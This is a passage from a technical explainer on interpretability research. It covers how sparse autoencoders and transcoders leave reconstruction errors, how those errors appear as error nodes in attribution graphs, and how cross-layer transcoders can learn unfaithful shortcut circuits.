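By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves 31% unexplained, and one with 64 times as many leaves 22%. The formula predicts that no SAE of this type, however large, would get below 18.6%. That limit is extrapolated from the sizes tested, and in some other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little.

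Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If this holds for transcoders, a prompt like the scrambled request would still be among the hardest even with a much larger dictionary.

Engels and colleagues then checked whether the two parts differ in content. They took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

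The nonlinear part of the error also proved hard to reduce. A slower, more careful search for which features should be active cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This is evidence that the nonlinear part doesn't come mainly from choosing the wrong features. SAE reconstructions from the preceding components of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that some of it has a traceable source.

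### What happens when researchers remove the errors

Removing errors is another way to find out what they do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in every layer of Pythia-70M. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The researchers then looked for the features and errors the model uses to choose a verb form, for example after "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete".

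Marks and colleagues tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. They call this share faithfulness, which is 1 if all of the performance remains and 0 if none does. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. They acknowledge that the comparison is partly unfair, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron.

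Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the performance of even large circuits. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. Features were also essential, since removing a few of the most important nodes destroyed performance even with every error left in place.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, repeated the test on Gemma-2 2B and again found the residual-stream errors much more important. It also found a problem with averaging faithfulness. When the model barely prefers the correct verb, the calculation divides by a number near zero and can give extreme values. Keeping only the 16,433 of 50,538 examples on which the model was confident lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the examples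 and failed almost completely on the others.

To find out what the errors contribute, they next set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their average values in all but the last two layers. This reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 ordinary features in layers 18 and 19 brought it back to roughly 0.8. For this task, the errors seem to matter largely because later layers use them to compute features that the SAEs capture.

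The researchers suggest that the model may build up a feature over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer detects only the finished version. They call this cross-layer superposition. But the errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or redundant copies of features they found. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers wanted to test for cross-layer superposition with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several layers at once, but could not train a good enough one. They also looked for logical combinations of simpler features in the errors, but the results were inconclusive.

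Removing an error may have an effect simply because it gives later layers an input unlike those they normally receive. An early study found that SAE errors hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, this difference disappeared in later studies that used more realistic changes, based on the difference between two real activations. In the verb task, though, the errors carried information about the subject's grammatical number. Replacing them with errors from a sentence whose subject had the other number pushed the model toward the other verb form.

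### What carries over to transcoders

An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the model has computed up to that layer, and anything it misses is lost to all later layers. A transcoder replaces only the MLP outputs, so the residual stream still carries the embeddings and all earlier contributions forward. The severe damage in Pythia is therefore a poor guide to the effect of transcoder errors, and the milder damage from removing MLP errors is a closer comparison.

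The results on linear error need similar caution. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so part of its error may be predictable simply because the MLP is partly linear. A skip transcoder captures this linear part by adding a linear connection from input to output that is exempt from the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues found that in GPT-2 this connection reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but did not improve their replacement scores.

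Researchers suspect that the skip connection in skip transcoders passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the connection predicts correctly lowers reconstruction error, but only what comes from features improves the replacement score. The connection can therefore predict an error without explaining where it comes from. In Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had some overall advantage, but less than cross-layer transcoders did.

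If cross-layer superposition is real, it would give CLTs an advantage over PLTs, because CLT features can write to many layers. CLTs do have higher replacement scores, but shorter paths also raise the score, so this is weak evidence for cross-layer superposition.

Errors also vary by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, the CLTs left about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last. The middle layers tend to contain the more abstract features, so the errors may be largest at a graph's most interesting steps.

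A large error isn't always an important one. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vector for a concept into a combination of directions that make particular words more likely and a remainder. The combination typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When Gurnee's team replaced this small part with the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the remainder.

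### Larger dictionaries and more active features

Adding features reduces the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, keeping the number of active features fixed. The unexplained variance was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so each doubling reduced it by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. It might take even more, because the formula doesn't include a floor, and Engels and colleagues found one for SAEs.

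Larger dictionaries also take more compute to train and split concepts into narrower features, which can make a graph harder to read. Enlarging the dictionary may not be worthwhile when the error is already small.

Letting more features be active has a similar effect. Doubling the number per token reduced the unexplained variance by about 9%. The graph becomes larger, but Lindsey and colleagues found that pruning can solve much of this problem. For a graph of a given size, starting with a transcoder that had 5 to 10 times as many active features as they ultimately wanted and then pruning the graph worked better than training a very sparse transcoder and not pruning.

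The joint review also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts and roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs, though not dramatically higher. "Incremental" CLTs, which save memory by sharing decoder weights, were about as good as ordinary CLTs if they had a skip connection, but no better than PLTs if they didn't. The researchers had not yet worked out why skip connections helped incremental CLTs but not PLTs.

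### Letting features move between layers

The middle layers are harder to reconstruct, so giving every layer the same number of active features is wasteful. Zhuo and colleagues addressed this with Cross-Layer TopK. For each token, it ranks the features of all layers together by how much they would write to the MLP outputs, and keeps the top 360. A middle layer can then have more active features than a late one.

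They compared it with three other ways of choosing features. All four transcoders were CLTs with 32,768 features per layer, and the graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
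| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Ameisen and colleagues used the JumpReLU thresholding method. Per-Layer TopK keeps ten features in every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares its features across layers and many tokens during training, but needs fixed thresholds afterwards. These thresholds were too high for many features, so fewer were active.

Cross-Layer TopK raised the replacement score by 0.04 over Per-Layer TopK, even though it reduced the average unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point. It also redistributed active features across layers, so that some middle layers had 12 to 14 instead of ten, while the last layer had fewer than one on average. As a result, the transcoder reconstructed the first 27 layers better and the last nine worse. Features from earlier layers can also write to the last ones, so late layers need fewer of their own.

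JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths to the output that don't start at an error node. Replacement scores are therefore easier to compare between transcoders with similar numbers of active features.

The advantage over JumpReLU may also depend on tuning. In this experiment, 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% for the two TopK methods. Lindsey and colleagues had found JumpReLU the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2, but warned that it needs careful tuning. Cross-Layer TopK needs less tuning because researchers set the number of active features directly.

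Even with the best of these methods, 38% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. This is almost the same as in the CLT graph of 18L's telephone prompt (39%), although the models and prompts differ. The completeness score is much higher than the 0.80 for 18L, but possibly only because the graphs have longer paths or the programs count nodes differently.

### Transforms instead of single directions

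If some of the error comes from structure that single features can't express, a different kind of unit might help. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers propose replacing an MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. A transcoder feature responds to one direction in its input, whereas each unit of a MOLT is a small matrix, active on only some inputs, that can map several input directions to several output directions.

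For example, a transcoder may need a separate feature for each arc of a circle to move a point around it, while a single transform could rotate the whole circle. The researchers hope to use such transforms in attribution graphs, where each would play a similar role to an attention head.

MOLTs and skip transcoders both use linear maps, but a skip connection applies the same map to every input, whereas the transforms in a MOLT switch on and off. It is still unclear how much this would reduce the influence of error nodes. The joint review lists the advantages and disadvantages of MOLTs as an open question, and at that time nobody had reproduced the method on open models.

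### Training transcoders to match the model's output

Ordinary training rewards a transcoder for reconstructing whatever makes up most of an MLP's output, whether or not it affects the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues cite an extreme case from research on SAEs, in which the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model had no effect on the model's behavior beyond the first token. A standard SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while an SAE trained partly on the model's final output used only two.

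This suggests also training transcoders on the model's final output. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with a skip PLT for GPT-2. They replaced all the MLPs at once, without error nodes, and trained the transcoders both to reconstruct each MLP's output and to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. They measured the difference in predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

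| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions matched much better, but the replacement score fell slightly. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. For example, if one layer's reconstruction is too small by 1 in some direction and a later layer learns to add 1, the final prediction is correct, but both layers have errors, and both appear in the graph as error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to reconstruction might have worked better, but they did not pursue the method.

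### Neurons have no error but make larger graphs

The simplest way to remove error nodes is to trace the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas question. A graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1.0.

Such a graph would be nearly unreadable, because thousands of neurons in each layer have nonzero values on any token. A high replacement score therefore shows that influence passes through the graph's named units, but not that anyone can understand those units.

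For a fairer comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest active neurons on each token and treated the rest as missing, so the graphs again had an unexplained part. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders left less influence unexplained than the neurons did, as measured by replacement score, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

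The researchers also tested how well a small set of neurons could replace the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B. At first, the reconstruction was worse than simply predicting the average output. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much better.

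Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behavior. This fits the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2, where predictions also improved although reconstruction did not. Part of the variance in an error node may therefore be irrelevant to the answer, but the node's influence in a particular graph still has to be measured separately.

Neurons were also easier to interpret than commonly thought, but only at their strongest activations. In a test of whether the texts that activate a unit have something in common, neurons did about as well as transcoder features at those activations, but clearly worse over the full range.

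The transcoders' main advantage was in very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. They chose the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features but for almost none of the neurons. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it is divided into specialized parts. So a graph of neurons can avoid reconstruction error and still have no single node for a phrase that matters to the answer.

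## What the graphs miss or distort without marking it

An error node records only a transcoder's failure to reproduce an MLP's output. A graph with no error can still leave out why attention heads moved information from one word to another. It also leaves out features that other features kept inactive, even when that suppression matters. And it can show the wrong steps, because a transcoder can reproduce every MLP output without computing it the way the model does. None of these problems lowers the completeness or replacement score.

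### Why attention goes where it does

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In its attribution graph, features at the earlier "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges are right, since attention heads copied the name from there. But the graph can't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier methods could explain this kind of copying in very small models, so attribution graphs might be a step backwards in this case.

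The gap is larger in multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B, and the graph traced this to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". The model's knowledge that 1945 is the right year must have played a part, but it doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made the graph essentially useless. Their case studies concentrated on prompts where attention was not central.

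### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on two residual stream vectors. One comes from the position that is looking for information (the query, $x_q$) and the other from the position it might read (the key, $x_k$):

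$$\text{score} = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

$W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If both vectors are sums of features, plus a bias and an error, multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^T\, W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $i$ is a feature at the query and $j$ is a feature at the key, with activations $a$ and vectors $v$. A large positive term means the head attends to positions with feature $j$ when feature $i$ is active at the query.

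Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. With this method, however, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe the model only very close to the original prompt.

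With this method, the "Aunt Sally" answer has two stages. At the first "Sally", heads match "first name" features with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then multiplied the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" by a negative factor, but only in the attention-score calculations of a selected 3–10% of heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because the frozen heads could no longer compensate.

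In the multiple-choice question, the relevant attention heads respond to "correct answer" features at the key position. They tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on B and injecting them into A or C changed Haiku's answer. But error nodes still hid much of how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

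Attribution graphs can show too few pathways as well as too many. The extension also found parallel routes that an ordinary graph would merge into one edge. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Some attention heads attend to "Sue" both because it follows "Mary" and because it belongs to an aunt's name. These reasons are independent, in that the features for one hardly interact with the features for the other.

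In another case, the choice of heads mattered more than the features they read. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that mark the statement as correct or incorrect receive strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", and the differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers. But the information travels through a different set of heads depending on whether the color fits. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18+5=23.

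The method explains a head's attention scores but not its attention pattern, which also depends on how positions compete for attention. If two positions score 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can see the negative contributions at every position, but still have to search for the important ones by hand. They also label heads only by their role on one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating attention heads more closely.

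### Features that matter because they are inactive

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt. Suppose a feature receives +5 from some features and −7 from others. Its pre-activation is −2, so it stays inactive, and the graph leaves out the feature and all its inputs, including the −7 that suppressed it. No error node marks the omission, because it isn't a reconstruction error.

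Graphs are likely to miss competition between pathways when one of them is suppressed early. For example, when Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, a graph of the answer shows the pathways to "basketball" but not the suppressed "can't answer" features.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown name such as Michael Batkin. They looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can add such features to a graph only if they already suspect which ones matter, and a large transcoder has tens of millions of features. One way to automate the search might be to ablate active features and see which inactive ones switch on. Lindsey and colleagues, in their joint review with other laboratories, list how to find the important suppressive edges as an open question.

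### A perfect reconstruction with the wrong steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a transcoder can be accurate and still misleading. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true if its two inputs differ, so the expression is true for four of the 16 possible combinations of inputs.

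The network has two MLP layers. The first checks for the two ways in which each pair can differ:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. For $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The second layer checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the true inputs and directly wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that didn't differ.

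A graph built from this cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have no error and perfect scores, but it would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, when in the real network the answer depends on the intermediate values. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real second layer does.

We can see why a one-step version fits by writing one down:

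$$i' = \sum_{s,t\, \in\, \{1,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the four terms recognizes one true input. The formula agrees with the two-step network on all 16 inputs, but not everywhere:

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f + g + h | Two-step answer | One-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last input is unlike anything in the training data, so the training loss can't distinguish the two versions.

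### Why the sparsity penalty favors fewer steps

For a true input, the two-step description needs three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND. The one-step description needs only one, which writes all three results. The CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If each result has size 1 and we ignore the tanh, the penalty is 3 for the three separate features and $\sqrt{1+1+1} \approx 1.7$ for the combined feature.

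A feature that writes equally strongly to $N$ layers incurs about $\sqrt{N}$ times the sparsity penalty of a feature that writes to one, while $N$ separate features incur $N$ times the penalty. The tanh increases the multi-layer feature's advantage because it brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. A TopK transcoder fixes that count directly, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the sparsity limit.

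One-step shortcuts usually need more features in total, since each combination of inputs may require its own. The sparsity penalty applies only to the features active on each token, so the limit on shortcuts is the number of features available. The toy network has only 16 inputs, but language has far too many combinations for a complete lookup table, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on a real model may have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

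### Signs of skipped steps in real models

The same researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer, so the imbalance seems to come from the cross-layer decoders.

In Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the direct support for the most likely token. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the direct support came from features in the first two layers. The prompts used for these measurements included memorized texts, hand-written examples and ordinary sentences from the web.

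This is suggestive, but the CLT and the per-layer transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. A CLT that works as intended should also shift influence toward early layers, because it represents a persistent concept only once, in the layer where the concept first appears.

CLTs don't always concentrate their features at the start of the model. The effect was weaker in the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Early layers did have more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3 against an average of 10, but the middle layers also had more than the average. With JumpReLU, the number peaked at 28.5 in layer 16.

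Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation. But a feature could also match no single neuron well because it represents several neurons in different layers that work together.

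### Two explanations of the MIT license

The choice of transcoder can also change the conclusion about a particular prompt. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT license, a standard software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes all forms of the word "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs. Together they single out the form "sell". This suggests that the model applies general rules of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorized text.

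The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Most of the important connections lead straight back to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or are active nearly all the time, so this graph suggests pure memorization.

The present-tense features became active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Negative steering on these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized. The features therefore represent something general that can affect the answer, and the CLT graph misses it.

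But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how Gemma completes the license. The model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added intermediate steps that don't exist. The steering results make this less likely, but they don't measure how much the present-tense features contribute without intervention.

Readers of an early version of the work raised several objections:

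- **The missing feature may be an isolated failure.** One example doesn't show that CLTs tend to miss intermediate features. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty creates a general incentive to do so, and said they were working on more cases.
- **Skipped steps may only matter if they lead to wrong predictions.** One reader suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but consider it insufficient, because two different algorithms can give the same answer on every possible input.
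- **The proposed remedy may not work.** The researchers suggested penalizing the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that writing to $N$ layers costs $N$ times as much. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

If the tanh has already made the penalty close to a count of features, changing how it measures decoder length should have little effect. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps between layers and reduce the compute needed for training.

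### What is gained by merging steps

Skipping layers is also the reason for using CLTs, because it lets one feature replace a chain of features that only amplify the same information. As a result, the average path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read and less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder misses one feature in a chain of seven, researchers can no longer trace the chain back to the prompt.

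But the Copenhagen graph shows how hard it is to tell repetition from a real step. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate Denmark features, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful in this case.

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

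Per-layer transcoders can't skip from one layer to another, but they can misrepresent what happens within a layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a single layer that calculates absolute values, treating each number in its input independently:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

An ordinary transcoder learned these units. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single input, whose first three numbers were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder then learned a feature for this input, although the original layer has no such unit. The sparsity penalty again explains the result, because the transcoder needs three active features to represent the input if it treats the numbers separately and only one if it memorizes the combination.

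The result is also relevant to the MIT license. Much software includes the license, so a transcoder's training data may contain many copies of it. A transcoder of either type could then memorize the text more than the model does, which would be another reason to doubt the CLT's account, even if cross-layer decoders were not the cause.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the toy example, this removed the memorized feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition would blur the Jacobian.

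The Jacobian can also be used to test a transcoder against the MLP it replaces. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the real MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely copied single neurons accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the other features alone had a similarity of about 0.05. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a reliable ground truth, though they are still useful for comparison with CLTs.

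### When a direct route may be a skipped step

The direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" in Haiku's graph could come from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skipping a step that the model takes. An early Dallas feature in the CLT might write directly to a late layer what the model computes there from Texas. If the CLT represented part of the second hop this way and part through Texas features, the graph would show two routes where the model has only one.

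To find out, researchers could remove the information about Texas from the original model's residual stream just before the layers that look up the capital, then let those layers respond normally. Suppose that in the graph the direct route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the Texas route adds 1. If the direct route is real, the logit should fall by about 1. If the direct route is a skipped step, the logit should fall by about 4.

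In the toy network, removing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer always makes the final answer 0, but the CLT's graph predicts no change.

In a language model, researchers would need to find the information about Texas without relying on the CLT, because a CLT that skips the step may have only some of the relevant features. They could search for a small subspace that represents the U.S. state, much as Feucht and colleagues did for months of the year. A per-layer or neuron graph of the same model would be an easier but weaker check.

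### When two similar routes may be one

Two similar routes in a graph may be a single mechanism that the transcoder has divided between several features, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. If two such features are active on one prompt, they can look like separate routes to the same word.

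Feature absorption is a related problem in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A graph for New York would then use a different node from a graph for Boston, even if the model processes the two cities the same way.

How often these problems occur depends on the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that their transcoders have neither by default, but that some changes to the training can cause both. Using neurons instead of transcoder features can also make one concept look like several. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in one layer, while the transcoder had dedicated "red" features that each combined two to four neurons.

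Checking whether the routes depend on different things is more informative about whether they are distinct than suppressing them separately and together. Suppression doesn't settle the question because if a transcoder splits a mechanism that adds 4 to a logit into two features that add 2 each, their effects add up just as those of two independent mechanisms would. The last-digit and size routes in the addition graph do depend on different things, so they are unlikely to be two halves of one mechanism.

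Another check is to retrain the transcoder from a different random start, because a division that changes between runs probably comes from the transcoder's training. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with about a million features each. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. That is roughly the number of neurons in the layer, counting positive and negative activations separately.
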